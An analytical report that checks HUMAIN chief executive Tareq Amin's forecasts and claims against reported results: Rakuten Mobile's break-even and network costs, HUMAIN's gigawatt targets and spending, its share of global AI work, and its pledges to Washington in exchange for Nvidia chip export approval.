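# Tareq Amin at HUMAIN: his targets, his pledges to Washington and the results so far

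## Who is Tareq Amin, and how did his earlier forecasts turn out?

Tareq Amin is a Jordanian-American telecommunications executive who has been chief executive of HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed artificial intelligence company, since May 2025. He spent most of his earlier career in mobile networks and made his name at Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese operator whose network he helped to build from scratch. At HUMAIN he makes public statements about what the company will build, how much of it has found buyers and how it will handle American technology. Those statements carry some weight because HUMAIN needs US approval to buy the most powerful chips and will probably need outside money as well. Martin (2026), in *HUMAIN prepares to go public*, reported that Amin was hiring a team to prepare a share listing, so investors may soon have to judge his forecasts when valuing the company.

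Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman announced HUMAIN on 12 May 2025, the day before a visit by US President Donald Trump. According to *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), published by the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, PIF owned the new company and the crown prince chaired it. He also chairs PIF. HUMAIN was to run data centres, sell cloud computing and develop AI models, including one for Arabic. The state oil company Aramco later bought a stake.

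Semafor reported that HUMAIN, PIF's new company, came out of the purchase and merger of existing Saudi AI businesses, including Aramco Digital, which Amin had run, and Saudi Company for AI, which PIF had set up in 2021. "Merger" may be too strong a word for what happened to Aramco Digital. People Matters' *Aramco Digital Appoints Dr. Ashraf AlTahini as CEO succeeding Nabil Al-Nuaim* (2026) shows that the company was still trading in 2026 and had its own new chief executive, so HUMAIN seems to have taken over only part of the business.

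Amin often uses a few technical terms when he talks about HUMAIN. Companies measure a data centre's size by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. An AI chip, often called a GPU, is a processor that trains or runs AI models. Training means building a model from large amounts of data, and inference means running the finished model for users.

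### The network at Rakuten

Amin worked at T-Mobile and Huawei and then at Reliance Jio, the Indian mobile operator, where he was senior vice president for technology development and automation, according to his biography at the Milken Institute. In 2018 he joined Rakuten, a Japanese online shopping and finance group that was about to become the country's fourth big mobile operator. He started as Rakuten Mobile's chief technology officer. In August 2021 he also became chief executive of Rakuten Symphony, a new company for selling Rakuten's network technology to other operators. He became chief executive of Rakuten Mobile on 30 March 2022 (Rakuten Mobile, 2022).

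Amin built an unusual mobile network at Rakuten, using an approach called Open RAN. A radio access network (RAN) consists of the antennas that link phones to the rest of a mobile network and the electronics that drive them. Operators have usually bought its hardware and software as a package from one manufacturer. Open RAN separates the two and sets common interfaces between the pieces, so an operator can combine radio equipment from several makers. Rakuten also ran the network's functions as software on ordinary servers, while older operators used purpose-built machines. In an interview with Amin carried by TechYes (2022), the interviewer called Rakuten's network the first Open RAN network in the world and credited Amin with pushing the concept into existence.

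Amin's commercial case for his network was its lower cost. In August 2022 he said it took 40% less capital to build and 30% less money to run than a traditional network, and that Rakuten could therefore win a price war, according to Mobile Europe's *Rakuten on track to break even in 2023 as revenues rise 64.5%* (2022). His figures varied, and The Mobile Network's *Tareq Amin out at Rakuten Mobile and Symphony* (2023) reports that he claimed 40% for both. Rakuten Symphony still publishes the 40% and 30% figures on its blog and cites an analyst's white paper for them. The paper is some support, but a vendor's blog is unlikely to cite one that disagrees.

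These savings are relative to a conventional network, so heavy losses do not refute them. A network can cost less than a rival's and still cost far more than its owner planned. *Rakuten's mobile misadventure* (The Star, 2023) describes more or less that situation. It reports that infrastructure costs spiralled, that the low-cost plan of Rakuten's founder, Hiroshi Mikitani, "did not pan out", and that a hurried rollout left the operator with a reputation for patchy coverage. By then the mobile business had run up 13 straight quarters of operating losses, totalling about $5.5 billion.

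### Break-even in 2023

The easiest of Amin's forecasts to check is his 2022 prediction that Rakuten Mobile would break even in 2023. The prediction was bold because the operator had just ended a free plan and was losing customers. Mobile Europe reported 5.8 million subscribers at the end of April 2022 and 5.46 million two months later.

The break-even date then slipped. Rakuten left the target out of its annual results in early 2023, according to Fierce Network's *Rakuten Mobile seems to back off its plans for 2023 breakeven* (2023). By that summer the company was talking about 2024, Fierce Network's *Ex-Rakuten boss Tareq Amin fetches up in Saudi* reported. When the full-year figures for 2023 came out, TelecomTV's *For Rakuten Mobile, scale is still elusive as it enters Phase 3* (2024) put break-even about another year away. Rakuten Mobile had too few customers. It had 5.42 million in October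 2023 and had earlier estimated that it needed between 8 and 10 million, according to Light Reading's *Rakuten says it's on track for 8 million mobile customers next year* (2023).

Rakuten Mobile's growth came after Amin left. The table uses results from Rakuten Group (2026) and, for the latest quarter, from Telecompaper's *Rakuten Mobile narrows quarterly losses as subscribers exceed 11 million* (2026). The 2024 row is calculated from the year-on-year changes Rakuten Group reported. EBITDA here is the operating result before depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment bought earlier.

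| Period | Lines at end of period | Operating result | EBITDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.30 million | –¥216.3 billion | –¥53.8 billion |
| 2025 | 10.01 million | –¥166.0 billion | +¥12.9 billion |
| July–September 2026 | 11.05 million | –¥30.3 billion | +¥8.7 billion |

Rakuten Mobile had its first profitable year by EBITDA two years later than Amin forecast, and it has still not broken even on operating profit. Operating profit seems the fairer measure for this network, because EBITDA leaves out the cost of construction, and the network was largely meant to be cheap to build.

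The estimate of 8 to 10 million customers also turned out too low. Rakuten Mobile had 10.22 million lines in September 2026 and was still losing money, according to 日本時事新聞's *楽天グループ、7〜9月期は最終赤字627億円 売上は最高、携帯の赤字は303億円に縮小* (2026). That count excludes the wholesale and backup lines included in the table's total. Asked in November 2026 when the business would turn a profit, Mikitani declined to give a date and said he should not make irresponsible statements.

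The net results of the parent company, Rakuten Group, are a poorer guide to Amin's record. The group lost ¥177.8 billion in 2025, its seventh annual net loss in a row, and Jiji Press' *Rakuten Group Posts Net Loss of 177.8 B. Yen* (2026) named spending on mobile base stations as a burden. But Rijo (2026), in *Rakuten loses 62.7bn yen in Q3 even as ad sales climb 11%*, traced the ¥62.7 billion loss in the third quarter of 2026 to tax on an internal reorganisation and losses on currency swaps, which had little to do with the mobile business.

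The later results support Amin to a fair extent on the engineering, but not on timing. The operator has roughly doubled its customer base since he left, and Sharad Sriwastawa, one of the two co-chief executives who succeeded him, had been his technology chief. The network evidently works at that scale and now covers its running costs. It is also not obvious that the growth was Amin's doing, since Rakuten Group attributed it to brand awareness through its other businesses, strong consumer sales and new corporate customers.

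### Coverage and outside customers

Amin was also determined to cover 100% of Japan, and he began well. Rakuten reached its target of 96% of the population several years early, according to Light Reading's *Rakuten says losses to shrink, eyeing 10,000-site 5G rollout in 2022* (2022). It could then rent less capacity from KDDI, a larger rival, to fill gaps in its own coverage. "We save an unbelievable sum of money on roaming," Amin told reporters and analysts.

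About a year later Rakuten signed a new roaming deal with KDDI. Chris Hoare, an analyst at New Street Research, doubted that it would help Rakuten's finances, since KDDI was unlikely to sell capacity at a price that undercut its own business. Fierce Network's *Tareq Amin departs from Rakuten* (2023) quoted him as saying that there is "no magic to building a mobile business", which he said takes capital and time, and Rakuten was running out of both. New Street also thought Rakuten was planning to add too little capacity to win much of the market.

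Leonard Lee of the research firm Next Curve was kinder. He thought coverage beyond 95% was a considerable achievement, and questioned whether the remainder was worth pursuing when Rakuten was not yet making money from the areas it already covered. Rakuten still had not closed the gap in 2026. Rakuten Mobile was again cutting back its roaming and conceded that worries about this had slowed consumer sign-ups, 日本時事新聞 reported. By then, Mikitani was looking to satellites in the longer term.

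Amin's public claims ran furthest ahead of events at Symphony. The business started with a large customer, the German company 1&1, which hired it in August 2021 to build Germany's fourth mobile network. In October 2022 Amin told journalists that Symphony was "already a unicorn", meaning a start-up worth at least $1 billion, and said he would soon share the justification. He also said it was about to announce deals with operators, including "brownfield" ones. A brownfield operator already has a working network and must fit new equipment into it, so such a deal would have shown that Symphony's technology could sell beyond newcomers like Rakuten and 1&1.

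Ten months later, Symphony had announced no major brownfield deal in 2023, according to The Mobile Network. The 1&1 project was running late because the German company had trouble securing towers and sites, so the delay was hardly Symphony's fault. Fierce Network could name only a few other customers, including the operator VEON, which had agreed to explore cooperation in Ukraine.

Symphony has done somewhat better since. Rakuten Group reported that Symphony made its first full-year operating profit in 2025, excluding one-off charges, and credited larger sales to key customers, whom it did not name. In the same year, the group wrote down the value of assets in its Symphony and Open RAN businesses, according to Quartr's *Rakuten Group (4755) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. A write-down normally means that a company expects to earn less from an asset than it once did. Symphony could stay in business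 and still fall well short of what Amin described in 2022.

He left both companies on 7 August 2023. Rakuten cited "personal reasons" and credited him with helping to establish the world's first fully virtualised mobile network, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin has left Rakuten* (2023). Lee called the departure a loss for the whole industry and said that Open RAN would not have got as far as it had without Amin and Rakuten Mobile. Lee's judgement is compatible with Hoare's, because Lee was assessing a technology and Hoare was assessing a business.

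### Aramco Digital and the Groq centre

In October 2023 Amin confirmed that he was joining Aramco Digital as chief executive. Aramco had launched the subsidiary that January to spread digital technology and AI expertise in Saudi Arabia and the wider region. In *Tareq Amin joins Aramco Digital as CEO*, TelecomTV expected him to focus on private 5G networks for industry, which would have followed naturally from his work in Japan.

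His best-known project there was an AI data centre. In March 2024 Aramco Digital and Groq, a Californian chipmaker, announced a partnership at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh. Groq calls its inference-only chip a language processing unit (LPU). That September Groq (2024) described the plan as "the world's largest inferencing data center". Groq's chief executive, Jonathan Ross, expected the site to be running by the end of the year with 19,000 LPUs, and the partners were considering 200,000 later, according to The Decoder's *Oil giant builds world's largest AI inference center in Saudi Arabia*.

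The first stage was ready close to schedule. Groq built the cluster in Dammam in December 2024 and brought it online in eight days, according to its press release, *Saudi Arabia Announces $1.5 Billion Expansion to Fuel AI-powered Economy* (2025). Amin and Ross opened the centre to international customers at LEAP in February 2025, with 19,000 LPUs live. Middle East AI News' *Groq opens EMEA's largest AI compute centre in Saudi Arabia* (2025) already called Amin the "former CEO" of Aramco Digital, so he had left that post some months before HUMAIN existed. The article reported his claim on stage that Saudi Arabia now had the lowest cost in the world for running AI models, but gave no figures. The centre, earlier billed as the largest of its kind in the world, was now billed as the largest in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

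Accounts of the $1.5 billion differ. Groq said in its release that the kingdom had committed the money to further expansion. Middle East AI News called it a combined investment by Aramco and Groq. Groq's chief revenue officer, Ian Andrew, said it was Aramco's money, in addition to what Groq had already spent, according to Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia to be global kingpin of AI grunt work* (2025). In two of these three accounts, the $1.5 billion was mostly promised for later stages and wasn't the cost of what opened in February.

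The later stages are much harder to confirm. Ross promised capacity for at least 25 million tokens a second by the end of March 2025 (a token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes), and the partners had spoken of eventually reaching one billion. Andrew's rough guess was more than 3.5 million LPUs during 2025, about 180 times the number then running. These were Groq's forecasts more than Amin's, but he inherited the project at HUMAIN. When he spoke to Semafor later in 2025, he wanted to expand the partnership to keep up with demand, and the two companies were again calling the site the world's largest inference hub. Semafor reported users in more than 130 countries but gave no chip count.

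## What has he said HUMAIN will build, and do the figures agree?

Amin's main target for HUMAIN is 1.9 GW of data centres by 2030 and about 6 GW by 2034. Either total would be a very large increase for Saudi Arabia, whose data centres totalled 467 MW in early 2026, according to official figures cited in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). The 2030 target has not changed since he gave it in May 2025, but several related figures have, including the date of the first site, the saving he offers customers and HUMAIN's future share of the world's AI work.

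### The deals behind the first targets

HUMAIN announced deals with several American technology companies in the days around its launch. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was to supply several hundred thousand GPUs over five years, beginning with 18,000 GB300s, according to TelecomTV's *What’s up with… Humain, Tareq Amin, US chip vendors, Deutsche Telekom* (2025). *AI Data Centers* (Werlé, Hamady and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), puts that deal at up to 500 MW. AMD, Nvidia's chief rival, agreed to another 500 MW over five years, and AMD (2025) said it and HUMAIN would invest up to $10 billion.

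HUMAIN and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, planned to put more than $5 billion into an "AI Zone" of servers, cloud services and staff training, according to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone*. Qualcomm, better known for phone chips, agreed to develop data centres for inference and to set up a chip design centre in Saudi Arabia.

Later that month Amin told the Financial Times that the American deals were worth $23 billion. The interview, which Bumfrey (2025) reposted in *#SaudiArabia seeks to use financial might to muscle into global AI industry*, puts the Qualcomm deal at $2 billion. The AMD, Amazon and Qualcomm deals total about $17 billion, leaving roughly $6 billion for Nvidia and any other companies. All of this was planned spending, with some amounts stated as "up to" a maximum, and HUMAIN did not yet have US permission to import the chips.

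The Nvidia and AMD deals together came to at most 1 GW, a little over half of what Amin was promising for 2030. In October 2025 Qualcomm said HUMAIN would deploy 200 MW of its chips, according to Semafor's *Saudi Arabia’s HUMAIN sharpens AI playbook* (2025). In November AMD (2025) announced that its joint venture with HUMAIN and the networking company Cisco would aim for up to 1 GW by 2030. With those additions, the announced chip deals cover about 1.7 GW, most of the 2030 target.

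### How the targets have changed

Amin has restated his plans every few months. The May 2025 entries in the table come from the Financial Times interview, and the June entries from Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN & AMD target 6GW of AI compute by 2034* (2025), which covered his appearance at an AMD event. The August entries come from Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg interview, and Newsio's *Saudi AI firm Humain is pouring billions into data* (2025), a copy of a CNBC article. Saba and Ramadan of Reuters reported the October capacity figure, and Alsaar and El-Tabei (2025) reported the ranking in *Saudi chases AI ambitions with homegrown firm pitched to global investors*. The early 2026 row is based on Fierce Network's *Humain plugs in to 'remarkable,' plentiful power for AI advantage* and Arab News' *Saudi Arabia aims to become world’s largest AI token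 exporter* (2026). The last row is based on Martin's *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI* (2026).

| Date | Capacity target | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1.9 GW by 2030, 6.6 GW by 2034 | Cost of $77 billion; first site of 50 MW with 18,000 Nvidia chips in 2026; 7% of world AI training and inference by 2030 |
| June 2025 | 1.9 GW by 2030, 6 GW by 2034 | First 50 MW by the end of 2025, then 50 MW a quarter; costs 30% below any competitor |
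| August 2025 | 1.9 GW by 2030, 6 GW by 2034 | Up to 100 MW in Riyadh and Dammam, opening in the second quarter of 2026; third-largest AI provider |
| October 2025 | About 6 GW | Saudi Arabia to be the third-largest provider of AI infrastructure, after the US and China |
| Early 2026 | No new figure | Costs 20–30% lower; Saudi Arabia to be the largest exporter of AI tokens |
| September 2026 | "a build towards 3 gigawatts", no date | Data centres cost $11–12 million per MW |

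The drop from 6.6 GW to 6 GW looks like rounding. Hancock still gave the 2034 figure as "over 6 GW" in September 2026, which fits either number. But the 600 MW difference is more than the combined capacity of every data centre in the kingdom at the start of 2026.

Some of the other differences probably come from press reporting. Arab News' *PIF’s HUMAIN to launch $10bn AI fund in global tech push* (2025) says HUMAIN will reach 6.6 GW "within four years", which seems to be a mistake for four years after 2030. Middle East AI News presented 1.9 GW and 6 GW as targets for the AMD venture alone. AMD itself gave 500 MW for the venture in May 2025 and up to 1 GW in November, so the larger numbers were almost certainly HUMAIN's company-wide targets.

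The start date changed. In June 2025 the AMD venture was due to have 50 MW running by the end of the year, but by November AMD expected it to begin operating in 2026 with a first phase of 100 MW. The August statements can be reconciled. CNBC reported that HUMAIN wanted to build 50 MW by the end of 2025 and another 50 MW each quarter after that, which makes 100 MW by the end of March 2026. HUMAIN could then have opened that capacity in the second quarter, as Amin told Bloomberg it would.

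At 50 MW a quarter, HUMAIN would grow from 50 MW at the end of 2025 to 1.05 GW by the end of 2030, short of its 1.9 GW target. Going from 1.9 GW to 6 GW in the following four years would take about 256 MW a quarter, five times the opening pace. Amin's answer, in Oxford Business Group's *Tareq Amin, CEO, HUMAIN*, is that multi-gigawatt projects have to work more like manufacturing than property development, with factories producing standard 100 MW blocks that crews assemble on site. He also said in June 2025 that construction had begun on two campuses with 11 data centres of 200 MW each, which would total 2.2 GW if HUMAIN filled them all.

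The 3 GW figure is the hardest to interpret. Amin used it when Martin asked about HUMAIN's capital needs, and it matches none of the earlier targets. It could be a cut to the 2034 plan, an increase for 2030, or the part of the programme that HUMAIN is now trying to finance. When asked whether he was raising his target, Amin did not present the figure as an increase, but said he could accelerate if "His Royal Highness" wanted him to.

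A cut also seems unlikely. Two days after Martin's interview appeared, Hancock still gave 1.9 GW and over 6 GW as the roadmap, and HUMAIN had just told Bloomberg that its timeline was on track. Later that month, MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reported an infrastructure award for a 6 GW HUMAIN campus. The award is for "early contractor involvement", which normally means the contractor helps plan the project before the full price is agreed, so it is decent evidence that HUMAIN still intends to build 6 GW but much weaker evidence that it will.

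### What the $77 billion would pay for

Dividing $77 billion by 6.6 GW gives about $11.7 million per MW. This is within the $11–12 million that Amin gave Martin as the industry's average for building data centres, so the $77 billion probably leaves out the chips. The table compares the $77 billion with other prices, each scaled up to 6.6 GW. The figure for the construction contract comes from MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026), and the figure for the chip loan comes from Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

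| Figure | Cost per MW | What it covers | Cost of 6.6 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin, May 2025 | $11.7 million | Probably construction without chips | $77 billion |
| Amin, September 2026 | $11–12 million | Data-centre construction | $73–79 billion |
| Riyadh contract, October 2026 | About $10 million | Engineering, equipment purchasing and construction for 100 MW | About $66 billion |
| AMD deal, May 2025 | Up to $20 million | Data centres, power systems, fibre links and AMD's chips | Up to $132 billion |
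| HUMAIN loan, November 2026 | Up to $11.7 million | GPUs only, for about 25 MW | Up to $77 billion |

Chips therefore roughly double the cost. Adding the loan's figure for GPUs to construction costs of $10–12 million per megawatt gives a total of around $150 billion for 6.6 GW, somewhat above the estimate from the AMD deal. The actual total may be higher, because lenders often finance only part of a purchase.

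Amin could also have meant that the first 1.9 GW alone would cost $77 billion, because the Financial Times interview gives the 2030 and 2034 targets together and then the cost of "the project". That would be about $40.5 million per MW, twice AMD's upper figure, and would have to include chips. This reading is less likely, though still possible, because spreading the $77 billion over the full 2034 target gives a figure close to his later construction price.

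Amin told Martin that HUMAIN builds some sites to order for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, which then buy their own GPUs. That is a reasonable argument for leaving chips out of the cost, but HUMAIN also sells inference itself, and somebody has to pay for the chips that run it. Whether HUMAIN's own bill is closer to $77 billion or $150 billion will depend largely on how it divides its capacity between the two businesses.

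### The share of the world's AI work

Amin told the Financial Times that HUMAIN aimed to process 7% of the world's AI training and inference by 2030. Six months later, Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*, reported a goal of 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034. Neither goal fits HUMAIN's capacity targets well.

Werlé and colleagues expect the world's data centres to need 198 GW of power in 2030, up from 86 GW in 2025, with AI accounting for over half of the 2030 total. AI would then need at least 99 GW, and HUMAIN's 1.9 GW would be at most 1.9% of that. A 7% share would take about 6.9 GW, more than three times what Amin plans to have by then.

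BCG's forecast could easily be wrong, but it would have to be far too high for the 7% figure to be right. For 1.9 GW to be 7% of the total, the world's AI data centres would have to need only 27 GW in 2030, less than a third of BCG's estimate for data centres of all kinds in 2025.

HUMAIN's 6 GW would be about 6% of AI power demand only if that demand stayed at its forecast 2030 level of 99 GW. BCG's figures imply that demand from all data centres will grow by about 18% a year. If AI demand grew at that rate after 2030, it would reach about 193 GW in 2034, and HUMAIN's share would be roughly 3%.

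Dividing HUMAIN's 2034 capacity by 100 GW gives roughly the two percentages, using 6.6 GW for the May 2025 goal and 6 GW for the later one. HUMAIN may have compared its own capacity for 2034 with someone else's forecast for 2030. This is a guess, but Middle East AI News' account of the June event mentions a projected shortfall of 100 GW in computing capacity by 2030.

Power is a rough measure of AI work. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a company that built all its sites after 2025 should have a larger share of the work than of the power. But to do 7% of the work with 1.9% of the power, HUMAIN would have to be almost four times as efficient as the average.

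### Third-largest what?

In August 2025 Amin told CNBC that he wanted HUMAIN to rank third worldwide as a provider of AI, after the United States and China. Taken literally, this ranks a company against two countries. By October, Argaam's *HUMAIN partners with Blackstone to build $3B data centers in Saudi* (2025) had reported it as an aim for Saudi Arabia, as had Alsaar and El-Tabei, but Kahn applied it to HUMAIN again in November.

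HUMAIN is unlikely to rank third among companies. Meta is planning a single 2 GW campus in Louisiana, and the Stargate project that Oracle is building for OpenAI should need 4.5 GW, according to Werlé and colleagues.

The goal makes more sense as a ranking of countries, which would also count other developers' sites. One of them, DataVolt, plans a 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, on the Saudi coast. But Saudi Arabia may have trouble coming first in its own region, because the United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans a 5 GW campus. Hancock reports that Saudi Arabia has 12 watts of data-centre capacity per person and the UAE around 50. The UAE has about a third as many people, so it probably still has more capacity in total.

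In February 2026 Amin went further, saying Saudi Arabia had what it needed to become the "world's largest AI token exporter". A country can export a lot of AI processing without using much at home, and only about 1% of HUMAIN's customers for it were in the kingdom in August 2025, according to Semafor's *PIF’s AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity*. But becoming the largest exporter would presumably mean overtaking the United States, a much larger claim than coming third. The claim is also hard to test because it has no volume or date.

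### The case for building in Saudi Arabia

Amin argues that energy is the main limit on AI infrastructure worldwide and that Saudi Arabia has plenty of it. In October 2025 he summed up the kingdom's offer as "abundant land, cheap and reliable energy, and strong connectivity", Semafor reported. In early 2026 he said more than 15 GW of power was available at the right price. He also said 16 government bodies had taken less than six weeks to identify 211 plots with access to over 14 GW, more than twice HUMAIN's target for 2034. Land looks plentiful, since by May 2025 HUMAIN had leased 2.3 square miles in the Eastern Province, enough for ten 200 MW plants by Amin's estimate, and was planning a park three times as large in Riyadh.

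Amin also told CNN in October 2025 that the existing grid had saved HUMAIN 18 months because the company did not need to build substations, according to Alrajjal in *Saudi Arabia is making a massive bet*. Later financing undercuts this claim. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported two loans to HUMAIN from the state's National Infrastructure Fund. One is the GPU loan, and the other provides up to $373 million for substations, transmission lines and grid connections, according to Nexithon Technologies. The second loan is meant to serve up to 1 GW, so the cost is small, at under $0.4 million per MW. The delay could matter more, because building substations and lines takes time that Amin said HUMAIN had saved.

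Spare power somewhere in the country also doesn't guarantee power at a particular site. According to Semafor, HUMAIN had secured electricity for only 100 MW by August 2025 and was still in talks about the rest. A year later Amin told Martin that he was not worried about grid capacity. *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026) suggests that others are less sure.

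Amin has scaled back his claims about cost. In June 2025 he and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, promised a total cost of ownership (the cost of buying and running the equipment) 30% below any competitor's. By November the comparison was only with the United States, according to Kahn, and in early 2026 the claimed saving was 20–30%. Some saving is plausible, since Werlé and colleagues put the cost of leasing data centres in the Middle East at up to 50% below the global average. But chips make up about half of the capital cost on the figures above. If chips cost the same everywhere, HUMAIN's other costs would have to be around half of a competitor's to bring the total down by 30%. The kingdom also subsidises electricity for data centres, according to the Financial Times interview, so the Saudi state pays for part of the saving.

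HUMAIN needs advanced chips and skilled staff as well as energy. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Alsaar and El-Tabei that Saudi capital "means little" without US permission to buy advanced chips, and that the kingdom was acutely short of AI talent. CNBC cited a Saudi minister's figure of a 50% hiring gap for AI jobs and also pointed to the cost of cooling data centres in the desert.

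War has since added a risk of attack, which cheap power does not reduce. Hancock reported that in March 2026 drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS had to move its customers' work to other regions. A customer now has to weigh a 20–30% saving in Riyadh against the risk of having to move its work too.

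## What has he promised the US government in return for AI chips?

Amin's clearest promise to Washington is that HUMAIN will never buy equipment from Huawei, the Chinese technology company where he once worked. In November 2025, three weeks after he described that promise, the US Commerce Department allowed HUMAIN to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or their equivalent. That is enough for about a twentieth of the data centres he plans for 2030, so HUMAIN will have to keep asking for permission to buy more.

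### Why HUMAIN needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, sorts countries into groups to decide which exports need a licence. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. China is in D:5, the group for countries under a US arms embargo. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, which reflects American concerns about missile technology. Part of the licence rule's purpose was to stop China from getting banned chips through other countries.

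In January 2025 the Biden administration published a much broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales to countries around the world. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, the day after HUMAIN's launch, that it was dropping the rule. The 2023 licence requirement for Saudi Arabia stayed in place, though people often think it ended with the rule. The law firm O'Melveny's *Trump Administration Modifies Direction of Regulating AI Chips* (2025) shows how easily this mistake arises. One paragraph lists Saudi Arabia among the countries that exporters could keep supplying without "additional license reviews", then ends by explaining that the 2023 requirement still applied there.

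The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since confirmed this in its own documents. The Diffusion Rule created a worldwide licence requirement, but BIS chose to enforce it only for the three D groups and for companies with headquarters or parents in D:5 countries or Macau, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS did not formally repeal the Diffusion Rule until November 2026, when it issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule also restored the earlier licence requirements for the D groups, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

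BIS issued three pieces of guidance on the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, and all three matter to HUMAIN. The first covers three AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS presumes that Huawei made them with American technology and without the necessary permission, so anyone who uses, sells, finances or services them, in any country, risks breaking US law. A company can try to rebut the presumption, but the law firm Crowell & Moring thought this would be hard in practice (*U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, 2025).

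The second piece was about data centres that use American chips to train AI models for Chinese companies. A licence could be needed only if the people involved knew that the model would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, and BIS did not allow them to deliberately avoid finding out.

The third listed warning signs and checks for companies selling AI chips. Several of them would draw attention to HUMAIN because it is new and large. BIS told sellers to check whether a customer was set up after October 2022, and HUMAIN dates from May 2025. It called for extra scrutiny of data centres of 10 MW or more, and HUMAIN's first sites were to be about 50 MW each. It also told sellers to be wary of any cloud provider that could not confirm that none of its users were headquartered in China. None of this suggests wrongdoing by HUMAIN, but it helps explain why American officials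 would want assurances from the company before it could buy chips.

### What Amin has said

By August 2025 HUMAIN had Saudi regulatory approval to buy 18,000 Nvidia chips, Capacity reported. Amin said that month that the purchase still depended on "the governance and the protocols and the approval of the US government", and called these "formalities" that HUMAIN would begin very soon.

By late October the formalities had become substantive negotiations. Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) reports that Amin said he was confident of approval because HUMAIN had given American officials detailed guarantees, including a pledge not to buy Huawei equipment. "In our case, I will never do that," he said.

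Amin has made the Huawei pledge publicly, but the evidence that he gave it to the US government as a guarantee is his own account. The Commerce Department's announcement three weeks later did not mention Huawei. It referred only to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department had still not published in January 2026, when Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged it to release them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the pledge is a binding condition of HUMAIN's licence or a statement of intent.

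The pledge is also less of a sacrifice than it may sound, because BIS had already warned the whole world not to use Huawei's AI chips. It goes further for Huawei's other equipment, such as networking gear and storage, which a data centre operator might well want to buy because of its price. But as reported, the pledge doesn't cover other Chinese manufacturers.

The pledge also does little to address Washington's main worry that American chips will end up serving China. A company could use no Huawei products and still rent its Nvidia chips to a customer in Shanghai. If HUMAIN has promised not to do that, the promise is presumably among the guarantees or conditions that remain private.

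### The November 2025 approval

On 19 November 2025, during the Saudi crown prince's first visit to the United States since 2018, the Commerce Department announced that it had approved AI chip sales to HUMAIN and to G42, a state-run AI company in Abu Dhabi. It said its Bureau of Industry and Security would monitor whether both companies met the conditions.

HUMAIN and G42 were almost certainly approved for up to 35,000 chips each. The US Commerce Department wrote in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that "both companies" were receiving approvals for "up to 35,000" chips, which could mean a shared total. However, Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported the figure as 35,000 "each", and so did Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) the next day.

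The limit applies to total computing power, so HUMAIN can apparently buy other American chips, including AMD's, as long as the total does not exceed that of 35,000 GB300s.

The 35,000 approved chips would need about 97 MW at the rate in HUMAIN's original plan, which was to put 18,000 Nvidia chips in a 50 MW first site. That is about 2.8 kilowatts (kW) per chip, including a share of the cooling and other equipment. Soliman's rule of thumb of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, or 2 kW each, gives 70 MW. The approval therefore covers between 4% and 5% of the 1.9 GW that Amin wants by 2030. The higher estimate seems to fit HUMAIN better because it comes from the company's own project, and it roughly matches the 100 MW that Amin said would open first in Riyadh and Dammam.

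The cost estimates are also close. Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) valued 35,000 chips at roughly $1 billion. HUMAIN's later GPU loan, at up to $11.7 million per MW, would imply about $1.1 billion for 97 MW.

The approval was large for a first phase but small for the whole plan. It covered nearly twice the 18,000 chips in HUMAIN's first Nvidia order, but filling 1.9 GW with GB300s would take about 20 approvals of the same size. Newswav's *Saudi AI firm Humain signs major Nvidia chip deal after US approval* reports that HUMAIN and Nvidia announced plans in the same week to deploy up to 600,000 units of Nvidia technology over three years. The approved chips are about 6% of that number, though the comparison is rough because the partners also planned data centres in the United States, where HUMAIN would not need an export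 licence to install chips.

It is hard to know how much Amin's guarantees influenced the decision. HUMAIN and G42 received the same allowance despite their different histories, and the Commerce Department linked both approvals to AI agreements between governments. The guarantees may well have been necessary, but the size and timing of the allowances seem to have more to do with diplomacy.

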